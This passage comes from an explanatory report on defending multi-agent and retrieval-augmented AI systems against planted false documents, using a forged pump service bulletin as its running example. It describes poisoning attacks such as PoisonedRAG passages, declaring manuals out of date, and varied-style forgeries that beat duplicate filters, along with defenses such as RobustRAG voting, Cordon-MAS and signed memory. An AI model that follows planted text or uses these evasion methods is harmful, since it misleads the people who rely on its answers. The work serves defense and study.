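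Operators rarely know whether the misled agents are a minority or a majority, so they can't easily predict whether discussion will help. Encouragingly, sound evidence sometimes spread better than false evidence. On a test of common-sense reasoning, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, whereas giving a false passage to one agent produced 25% to 28% of the loss from doing so with all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions, and for one model it disappeared.

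Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, analyze the same trade-off mathematically, with jurors who gather separate evidence before they deliberate. There are m pieces of evidence, of which ℓ, more than half, support the better of two options. The process runs as follows:

1. Each juror draws k pieces at random and favors the option that most of them support.
2. The group takes a majority vote.
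3. Jurors who disagree with the result reveal all their evidence for their own side. The others say nothing, since they are content with the outcome.
4. Everyone adds the new evidence to their own and votes again. This repeats until nobody who disagrees has anything left to reveal.

Take 100 pieces of evidence, 60 for the better option and 40 for the worse, and a very large jury. For any odd k below 80, the first vote is almost certainly right, by Condorcet's reasoning, though a minority dissents. That minority holds, between its members, all 40 pieces for the worse option, and reveals them. What follows depends on how much each juror had read, as these results from Bauer and Haret's theorem show:

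| Evidence each juror draws (odd k) | What happens after the first vote |
|---|---|
| Up to 39 | Everyone switches to the worse option, and deliberation ends there |
| 41 to 63 | The majority switches to the worse option, then back once the remaining supporters of the better one reveal their 60 pieces |
| 69 to 79 | The majority stays with the better option |
| 81 or more | Nobody ever favors the worse option |

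Jurors who have read 39 pieces or fewer cannot hold more than 40 for the better option, so the large amount of opposing evidence sways them all. The evidence that would correct them is scattered among people who had no reason to share it. Bauer and Haret also give a three-juror example in which a single disclosure turns a correct two-to-one majority into a unanimous vote for the worse option.

Jurors who read little would have done better to stop at the first vote. Those in the second row do worse if they stop after one round of discussion, so Bauer and Haret favor letting a discussion finish. An operator could record each agent's answer before the agents exchange messages, then compare that vote with the one after discussion. If the majority changed, the discussion affected the result, and the operator would have good reason to check the documents the agents relied on in the discussion.

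The model makes the pessimistic assumption that jurors cannot reject evidence, but also the optimistic one that all the evidence is genuine. If the 40 pieces included forgeries, the jurors who found them would spread them to everyone else through discussion. In the same way, a forged bulletin in one agent's source could reach all five of the maintenance firm's agents through their messages, even though the other four never searched that source.

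Agents don't need to exchange arguments for this to happen. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose four of 48 newly written songs, read the lyrics and decide which to recommend. They ran a separate population of agents for each of 13 models. Some agents saw only the titles, while others also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

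Without the counts, two halves of a population recommended songs in nearly the same proportions. With them, separate groups running the same model favored different songs, depending on what the first few agents happened to like. For all 13 models, when the list also ranked the songs by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did. Most models herded more than people had in a similar experiment with music downloads, although the songs and task differed.

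More capable models were less prone to this herding. But when seven models answered separately, Ross and colleagues found that pairs with higher general ability behaved more alike. A more capable model may therefore be less easily swayed by its peers' choices but more likely to reach the same conclusion as they do from the same evidence. Neither study tested both effects together using a shared false document.

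### Varying models and inputs together

To learn how much each kind of diversity contributes, researchers need to test all four combinations of same or different models and same or different evidence. Schneider and Schramm (2025) did this for forecasting in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*. Groups of three agents estimated the probabilities of 202 events from a forecasting tournament, such as election outcomes and economic developments. The mixed groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, and the uniform groups had three copies of one of these models. Either all three agents received the same three pieces of background information, or each received a different one.

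The agents forecast alone, then read one another's forecasts and reasoning and forecast again. The table gives the group's log loss before and after this exchange. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and lower scores are better.

| | Same information | Different information |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | 0.525, then 0.545 | 0.517, then 0.525 |
| **Different models** | 0.501, then 0.481 | 0.475, then 0.453 |

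Before the exchange, the groups ranked as one might hope, with those that had both kinds of diversity scoring best. But the gaps are small compared with the spread of scores between questions, and Schneider and Schramm did not test whether they were significant. They did test whether the exchange helped, and found a significant improvement only in groups of different models with the same information. The same-model groups got slightly worse, though not significantly.

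The comparison reveals little about the effect of giving agents different evidence, because the background information was almost no help. Agents that received all of it forecast no better, within the margin of error, than agents that received none. This matters because, according to *PACE*, separate evidence can bring a gain only if the agents' pieces together reveal something about the answer that their common evidence does not. The comparison also included no deliberately false information.

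Some independent evidence suggests that mixing models in a discussion helps. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) had small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimate the number of disks in a jar from the same photograph. After discussion, mixed groups of three came closer to the truth than the average of their first guesses, while groups made up of copies of one model did not improve. The photographs were genuine, so the models' different errors could cancel out, but this would not have corrected for a doctored photograph that they all saw.

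*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared models that judged claims from the same fixed evidence. Its results support Kim and colleagues' finding that using models from different developers does little to make their errors differ. Among pairs of different models, a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba made the most similar errors, more similar than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Correlation also varies with the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models correlated at 0.38 to 0.50 on a route-planning problem but negatively on another task.

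To compare the four combinations, Ross and colleagues divide the part of an agent's behavior that isn't a response to the truth into three components: one shared by agents on the same model family, one shared by all agents because of their surroundings, and one particular to each agent. Suppose, as an invented example, that these account for 30%, 40% and 30% of the variance. Two agents with the same model and the same inputs then have a correlation of 0.7. If one agent switches to a different model family, they share only the second component, and the correlation falls to 0.4. If separate inputs mean that the second component is no longer shared at all, the correlation is 0.3 for agents on the same model family and 0 for agents on different ones.

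The example treats model families as independent, but capable models were similar to one another in the paper's own experiment, which contradicts that assumption. Mixing models therefore probably helps less than the example implies. A false document in a shared source increases the second component, and changing models does not reduce it.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends reporting both model diversity and evidence overlap when evaluating groups of agents, but few evaluators do. The tests of approval checks described at the start varied both factors and found that a second source helped far more than a second model, though they used two checks on an action, not a group voting on an answer. No published experiment appears to have tested all four combinations of same or different models with same or different evidence on a voting group with a planted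 falsehood. Becker and colleagues' passages would suit such an experiment well, but their study included no mixed-model groups.

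## Answering from each document separately and counting sources by origin

A firm with only one knowledge base can't give its agents separate sources, but it can limit how much any one document affects their answers. The usual method is isolate-then-aggregate, in which a model answers the question from each retrieved document separately and a program combines the answers. The panels in earlier experiments read all their passages together, so one forged passage could sway every vote. *TriShieldRAG*, which tested such a panel, concludes that independence comes from isolation, not from using models from different vendors.

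### One vote per passage

The method's best-known form is RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. For multiple-choice questions it works like this:

1. The retriever returns k passages, ten by default.
2. The model answers the question k times, with one passage in the prompt each time.
3. The system returns the answer with the most votes.

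Suppose an attacker can get up to t of his own passages into the k that the retriever returns. He may know everything about the system, write anything he likes and put his passages at any rank. His passages push out at most t of the lowest-ranked sound ones, so at least k − t stay. Because the model answers from each passage in a separate prompt, his text can't change its answers from the sound passages, and he controls at most t votes.

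This guarantees that if the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by more than t votes among the k − t sound passages that remain, the t planted passages can't change the result, whatever they contain.

Suppose the pump question returns ten sound passages. In order of rank, they produce the answers 80, 80, none, 80, 90, 80, none, 80, none and none. The 90 comes from a misread table, and "none" means the passage doesn't mention the limit.

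| Planted passages (t) | Sound votes for 80 | Sound votes for 90 | Lead | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | No |

With three planted passages, an attacker who wants the answer 120 still loses by four votes to three. The guarantee fails anyway, because the attacker could use those passages to support the existing wrong answer, 90, and tie it with 80.

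An operator who looks at ten votes doesn't know which passages are planted and has to guess their number, t. If the winning answer leads by more than t votes, removing any t votes would still leave it in front, so the sound passages alone would have given the same answer. In the example with two planted passages, 80 gets five votes, 120 gets two and 90 gets one, so the lead of three is enough.

The guarantee protects whatever answer the sound passages support, true or not. It also requires several passages that support that answer. If the knowledge base holds only one manual for the pump, 80 leads by a single vote, and one false bulletin creates a tie. Xiang and colleagues accept this limit, saying that the problem has no solution unless the useful passages outnumber the malicious ones, since even a person reading the same passages could not answer reliably.

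Isolation has a drawback. A model given both the manual and the bulletin might detect the conflict, and some models would then decline to answer. A model given only the bulletin has nothing to compare it with and will probably answer 120 °C. Isolation therefore makes the bulletin more likely to get a vote, but limits it to one.

### Answers in free text

Votes are harder to count when answers are sentences, since "80 °C" and "the limit is 80 degrees" should count as the same answer. Xiang and colleagues propose two solutions.

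The first extracts keywords from each reply and counts each keyword once per reply, so a planted passage can add only one to any count. The system keeps the keywords that enough replies contain, then asks the model to answer from those words alone. The default threshold is a fifth of the replies that gave an answer, up to three. With ten such replies, a keyword must appear in two, so one that comes only from a single forged passage is dropped. If only the manual and the bulletin produce an answer, the threshold is below one, so both figures pass and the model has to choose between them.

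The second method builds the answer one word at a time. For each word, the system runs the model on every passage separately, adds up the probabilities for each possible next word, and normally picks the word with the highest total. Each passage can add at most 1 to any word's total, which again limits the influence of a forged passage.

The RobustRAG evaluation used two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, on 100 questions per dataset. Each question came with ten Google results, one of which the attacker controlled. Certified accuracy, the share of questions shown to be answered correctly under any possible attack of that size, was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions, 31% to 38% on short-answer questions about the news, and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions.

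These certified figures look low beside the measured results. In actual attacks with false passages on the two short-answer sets, the undefended systems gave the attacker's answer 37% to 80% of the time and RobustRAG 3% to 15%. The measured rates cover only the attacks that were tried, while the certified figures hold against all attacks, so a determined attacker's success would fall somewhere between the two. In most of the question-answering tests, the defense hardly reduced accuracy when there was no attack. On the news questions, for example, the best version was right 71% of the time, against 69% for the undefended system.

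Certified accuracy falls as the attacker controls more passages and reaches zero at five out of ten.

### What isolation costs

Answering from each document separately works poorly when a question requires combining several passages. Suppose the question is what temperature a pump's seal can withstand. One document says that the seal is rubber, and another gives the temperature limit for each seal material. Neither contains the full answer, so a model that reads them separately replies "I don't know" each time. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into parts.

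Putting several passages in each prompt helps a little. In one test, groups of three removed a 7-point loss of accuracy. But ten passages make only four groups, so one forged passage corrupts a quarter of the votes instead of a tenth.

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object that the method rarely suits real systems because each good document must be enough by itself to answer the question, the retriever must return plenty of them, and a separate model call for each takes a lot of computation. The first two objections are strong, especially for obscure questions. The added computation is smaller than it sounds, since each call handles one short passage, and Xiang and colleagues found that answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long.

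Pathmanathan and colleagues instead try to stop planted documents at the search stage. One of their methods splits each document into fragments and averages their embeddings. The other hides parts of a document and checks whether its match with the question drops sharply. Both target text that someone added to make an irrelevant document rank highly. The false service bulletin is about the pump's temperature limit, so these methods would probably not stop it.

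Researchers have also tried to improve on the vote. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) links documents that contradict one another in a graph and selects a set with no contradictions, favoring the more reliable documents. It has a similar guarantee for a limited number of corrupted documents. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) samples several combinations of the retrieved texts and uses their positions in the embedding space to find a subset that the attacker has not distorted. Its best reported result, which is not typical, is a 1% attack success rate with 71% accuracy.

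Neither RobustRAG nor ReliabilityRAG can help much once planted passages make up most of those retrieved. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested both with five planted passages per question and five retrieved, a level of poisoning far beyond what either guarantee covers. On HotpotQA, PoisonedRAG's passages succeeded about 90% of the time against an undefended system, 59% to 74% against RobustRAG and 91% to 96% against ReliabilityRAG, depending on the model.

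### Keeping the writer away from the documents

A different design limits what form a document's influence can take. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, start from the observation that a model may notice suspicious text and follow it all the same. When they told a model to look for contradictions and ignore doubtful passages, attack success fell only from 34% to 24%, and the model's reasoning sometimes mentioned the contradiction before it endorsed the false claim. In their system, the model that writes the answer never sees the retrieved text. Four agents divide the work:

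- The Extractor reads the documents and turns them into short structured claims, each with its source.
- The Auditor compares the claims with one another and rejects risky ones. It never sees the documents.
- The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are sufficient, insufficient or in conflict.
- The Synthesizer writes the answer from the claims that passed.

This removes persuasive wording and most chances for hidden commands. It does not remove a false claim, because "pump limit: 120 °C" fits on a card as easily as the truth does, so the Auditor has the most important job. It gives each claim a risk score,

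R = I × (1 − S),

where I is how much the answer changes if the claim is left out, and S is the share of claims about the same thing, from other documents, that agree with it. A claim with R above 0.65 is out. The score is high for a claim that changes the answer a great deal but has little support.

Yu and colleagues tested this on 50 questions from each of five datasets, using passages written to survive a system's usual processing. Attacks succeeded in an average of 27.5% of cases with no defence, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS. In a separate test of Cordon-MAS's parts, attacks succeeded in 6% of cases against the full system, 29% without the Gate and 41% without the Auditor. Hiding the raw text from the writer therefore does little against false claims unless something also checks the claims against other sources.

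Swapping the base model made little difference. Attack success stayed between 0% and 6% on the two datasets tested, whether the model was GPT-4o, DeepSeek or Qwen. Each test used the same model in every role, so the results don't show whether an Auditor from another company would catch more attacks.

The low attack success rate depends on which questions are sampled. On one dataset, it rose from 2% to 26.5% with a different random sample. Even without an attack, the system answered only 60% of questions, and 40% on HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from several documents. When it did answer, it was right more often than the undefended system, so it answered about 49% of all questions correctly, against 53% for the undefended system. Each answer cost 2.8 times as much.

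The method is weak when several documents make the same false claim. When Yu and colleagues planted documents that supported one another, 70.3% of the false claims got past the Auditor, and 63.3% got past the whole system. In an invented example, every claim has an influence of 0.9. With one false bulletin and one manual, neither claim has any support, so both score 0.9 and the Auditor rejects both. The firm gets a refusal, which is a decent outcome. With three false bulletins and one manual, each false claim agrees with two of the three other claims, so its S is 2/3, its R is 0.3, and it passes. The manual's claim still has no support and scores 0.9, so it is the only one the Auditor rejects.

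A claim that appears in only one honest source therefore looks forged, and a lie that one attacker plants three times looks well supported. Yu and colleagues say that once the attacker controls all the evidence the Auditor sees, no check inside the collection can tell faked agreement from real agreement. They suggest using outside information, such as records of where a document came from.

### Memory that anyone can add to

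Agents with a shared memory face a harder version of the same problem, because ordinary use of the system adds entries to that memory. *SMSR*, a preprint by a single researcher, tests two defences together.

The first defense is a signature. When the system stores an entry, a server computes a short code from the entry and a secret key, and at retrieval the system ignores entries whose code doesn't match. This reduced attack success from 93–100% to zero for an attacker who had broken into the database and written entries directly. The attack still succeeded 93–100% of the time when a legitimate user planted a false entry through normal use, because that entry received a valid signature.

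The second defence is a relative of isolate-then-aggregate. The system retrieves m = 20 entries, draws k = 5 of them at random, answers from those five, and repeats this five times with fresh draws. The majority wins. If t of the 20 entries are planted, a draw contains none of them with probability

C(20 − t, 5) / C(20, 5).

In the worst case, every draw that contains a planted entry gives the attacker's answer, so the attacker's chance of winning is at most the probability that three or more of the five draws contain a planted entry.

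| Planted entries | Chance that a draw contains one | Upper limit on attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% |

In 450 trials with one planted entry, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time, just under the limit, and the rate was the same for two Claude models. But it rose to 37.8% when there were ten honest entries instead of about twenty. The 450 trials also had only one planted entry each, and a user who can plant one can usually plant three.

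The experiment's results also depended on how votes were counted. Draws without the false entry produced replies like "I don't know" in many different wordings, while the others repeated one specific figure. A vote that counted identical replies therefore chose the attacker's answer in 93.3% of 15 scenarios, even when most draws were clean. Counting the same replies by meaning reduced this to 13.3%. Meaning was easy to judge in the test because each scenario had a known right answer and a known false one. An operator has neither and would need a program that groups replies by what they claim.

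*SMSR* includes a proof that no filter that looks only at an entry's content can give a guarantee against poisoning, because an attacker can always write fluent, relevant text that passes it. The proof concerns the worst case, so such filters may still stop careless attackers. It is still a formal reason to check who wrote a document as well as what it says.

### Many documents, one author

Some defences look for forgeries that resemble one another, since an attacker who writes five passages for one purpose tends to repeat himself. *TriShieldRAG* points out that removing exact duplicates doesn't work, because a language model words each passage differently. Comparing meanings works better. In tests by Chen and colleagues, two filters that group similar passages cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG passages on HotpotQA to about 2%.

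*Divide and Doubt* then shows that this protection is weak against an attacker who expects it. The researchers planted passages that differed in style and gave different reasons for the same false answer, along with one that cast doubt on the evidence for the true answer. Against the same two filters, attack success rose to between 26% and 38%. When the researchers stopped limiting how much wording the passages shared, the filters kept 43% of the planted passages, compared with 91% when the overlap was low. The tests used 100 questions per dataset and three open-weight models. On HotpotQA, the gain over the PoisonedRAG passages was 58 to 60 percentage points against a filter that looks for unusual wording and suspiciously close matches to the question, and smaller against the other defences.

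One author with a language model can write five passages in a few minutes, each in its own style and with its own argument, and an operator might take them for five people's opinions. Variety in wording used to be weak evidence that passages had different authors, but now it is almost no evidence.

Asking several knowledge bases is another way to look for independent support. *Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCollaRAG, in which a server sends each question to several sources. A neural network scores the credibility of every returned document from its content and its links to the others. A language model also assesses doubtful cases, and only documents with high scores reach the model that writes the answer. Each source also has a reliability rating, which rises or falls gradually with the scores of its documents.

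Rating sources on past behavior helps against a source that is often wrong. It helps less against an attacker who supplies accurate documents for months and then one false bulletin about the pump. The scheme also treats its sources as separate, and the scores are of little use until an operator has established that they are.

### When two sources count as one

Counting by origin means giving one vote to each place a claim first came from, however many documents repeat it. The justification is the same as for agents. Suppose a source reports a temperature limit with probability 0.9 if that limit is correct and 0.05 if it is not. One such report multiplies the odds in favor of that limit by 0.9 / 0.05 = 18. Three reports from sources that err independently multiply the odds by 18³, or 5,832. Three copies of one report still multiply them by only 18, because the copies are equally likely to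 exist whether the original was right or wrong.

Several kinds of repetition should therefore count once:

- Copies, translations and reworded versions of one text. A distributor's page that reproduces the pump manual adds nothing to the manual.
- Syndicated text, such as one agency report on fifty news sites.
- Pages that cite one another, or that all lead back to one page. The retracted Cureus article that cited the bixonimania papers was a separate publication, but not a separate source for the claim that the disease exists.
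- Pages under one person's or organisation's control, however many web addresses they use. The Pravda network has sites in dozens of languages and one origin.

A source that repeats a claim can add evidence if it checked the claim first. If a distributor ran the pump on a test bench before publishing the limit, his page would be evidence, because he might have found a mistake. A news site that calls the minister before printing an agency report also adds some evidence. How much a source adds depends on how likely its check was to catch an error.

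Whether two sources are independent also depends on which error the operator is worried about. A manufacturer's manual and its test records are good checks on each other for misprints, but not for exaggeration by the manufacturer. If the worry is a forger who can post on the web, what matters is which documents he can write to.

Software can find some of these connections by comparing wording, links, publication dates and ownership. A shared mistake is strong evidence of a connection, since two authors who make the same error in a part number have probably not worked separately. It isn't proof, because Knight and Leveson's programmers made identical mistakes while working independently.

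When the evidence is unclear, merging two sources is usually safer than counting them separately, because wrongly merging two honest sources loses one vote, while wrongly splitting one attacker into five sources adds four. Merging is dangerous in one case, when a forger copies the manual and changes only one figure, from 80 to 120. A program that groups sources by similarity would treat the two versions as a single origin that contradicts itself, and the genuine manual might lose its vote. The system then has to establish which version came from the manufacturer, which it can't do by comparing the texts.

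The RobustRAG rule also works if we count origins instead of passages. The result is then safe if the leading answer is ahead by more origins than the attacker controls. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the pump. Six are web pages by one forger that say 120. The other four say 80, and they are the manual, two copies of it, and the firm's own record of a limit its engineers measured. Counting passages makes 120 the winner by six to four, but counting origins makes 80 the winner by two to one.

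The same care applies to the agents' answers. If five models each read those ten passages separately, they produce fifty answers, and counting each answer as a vote would give the forger's pages thirty votes. Comparing the models' answers to one passage can help settle what it says, since one model may misread a table. After that, the passage should count only as part of its origin, regardless of how many models read it.

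### What signatures and records can show

Counting by origin works only if the operator can tell origins apart. Each of the available methods establishes something narrow.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing texts | That two documents share wording | Who wrote either, or that reworded text has one author |
| Web address or account name | Which address published the text | That two addresses have different owners |
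| Provenance record | When a document entered the collection, from where and who changed it | Anything that happened before the record began |
| Digital signature | That the holder of a certain key approved exactly this text | That the text is true, or that nobody stole the key |

Signatures are well suited to stopping the forged pump bulletin. It falsely claims that the manufacturer raised the limit, so checking who published it nearly settles whether it is true. If the manufacturer signs its bulletins and the knowledge base accepts service notices only with that signature, it will reject the forgery before any of the five agents reads it. The same check stops CorruptRAG's trick of declaring the manual out of date, because the system accepts such claims only from the manufacturer.

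For many claims, a valid signature doesn't show that the text is true. Germain could have signed his article about a hot dog contest that never took place, and the signature would have been valid. In *SMSR*, signed false entries succeeded as often as unsigned ones did when there was no defence. Somebody must still decide whom to trust on each subject. This is easy for pump limits, but it is the main difficulty with news about a war.

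A signature requirement also excludes legitimate documents. Old manuals, scanned service notes and most web pages are unsigned, so requiring signatures everywhere would protect the knowledge base but leave it nearly empty. A firm could require them only for questions where a wrong answer does serious harm. Relying on one key also creates a new shared dependency. If someone steals the manufacturer's key, every agent that relies on it will accept whatever the thief signs, regardless of which company built the agent's model.

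### The price of another vote

If a system counts passages, an attacker can outvote four sound ones that support the true answer by publishing five false pages, which a language model can write for almost nothing. Counting by origin adds the expense of creating each new identity, since the attacker then needs five origins that the system accepts as separate to outvote four sound ones.

How difficult this is for the attacker depends on what the system accepts as an identity. If a new domain name is enough, he can buy five domains. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one party pretends to be many. The Pravda network already does this. If the system requires sites with years of history, or publishers the firm has approved by name, he must wait, buy an established site or break into one. These options are slower and riskier, and an identity is hard to reuse after someone discovers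 the fraud.

Counting origins equally makes sense only if they are equally hard to corrupt, and an attacker will start with the one that has the weakest security. If he breaks into an origin that others copy, he doesn't need to create any new identities. The copies will repeat his version, and an operator who still lists those pages as separate sources will count each one as support for it.

These measures make it harder for a forger to outvote several honest sources. But when the manual is the only honest source, the forger needs one accepted identity to tie and two to win. For a fact that few web pages mention, asking the manufacturer to confirm the figure, or measuring it, helps the firm more than any rule for counting pages.
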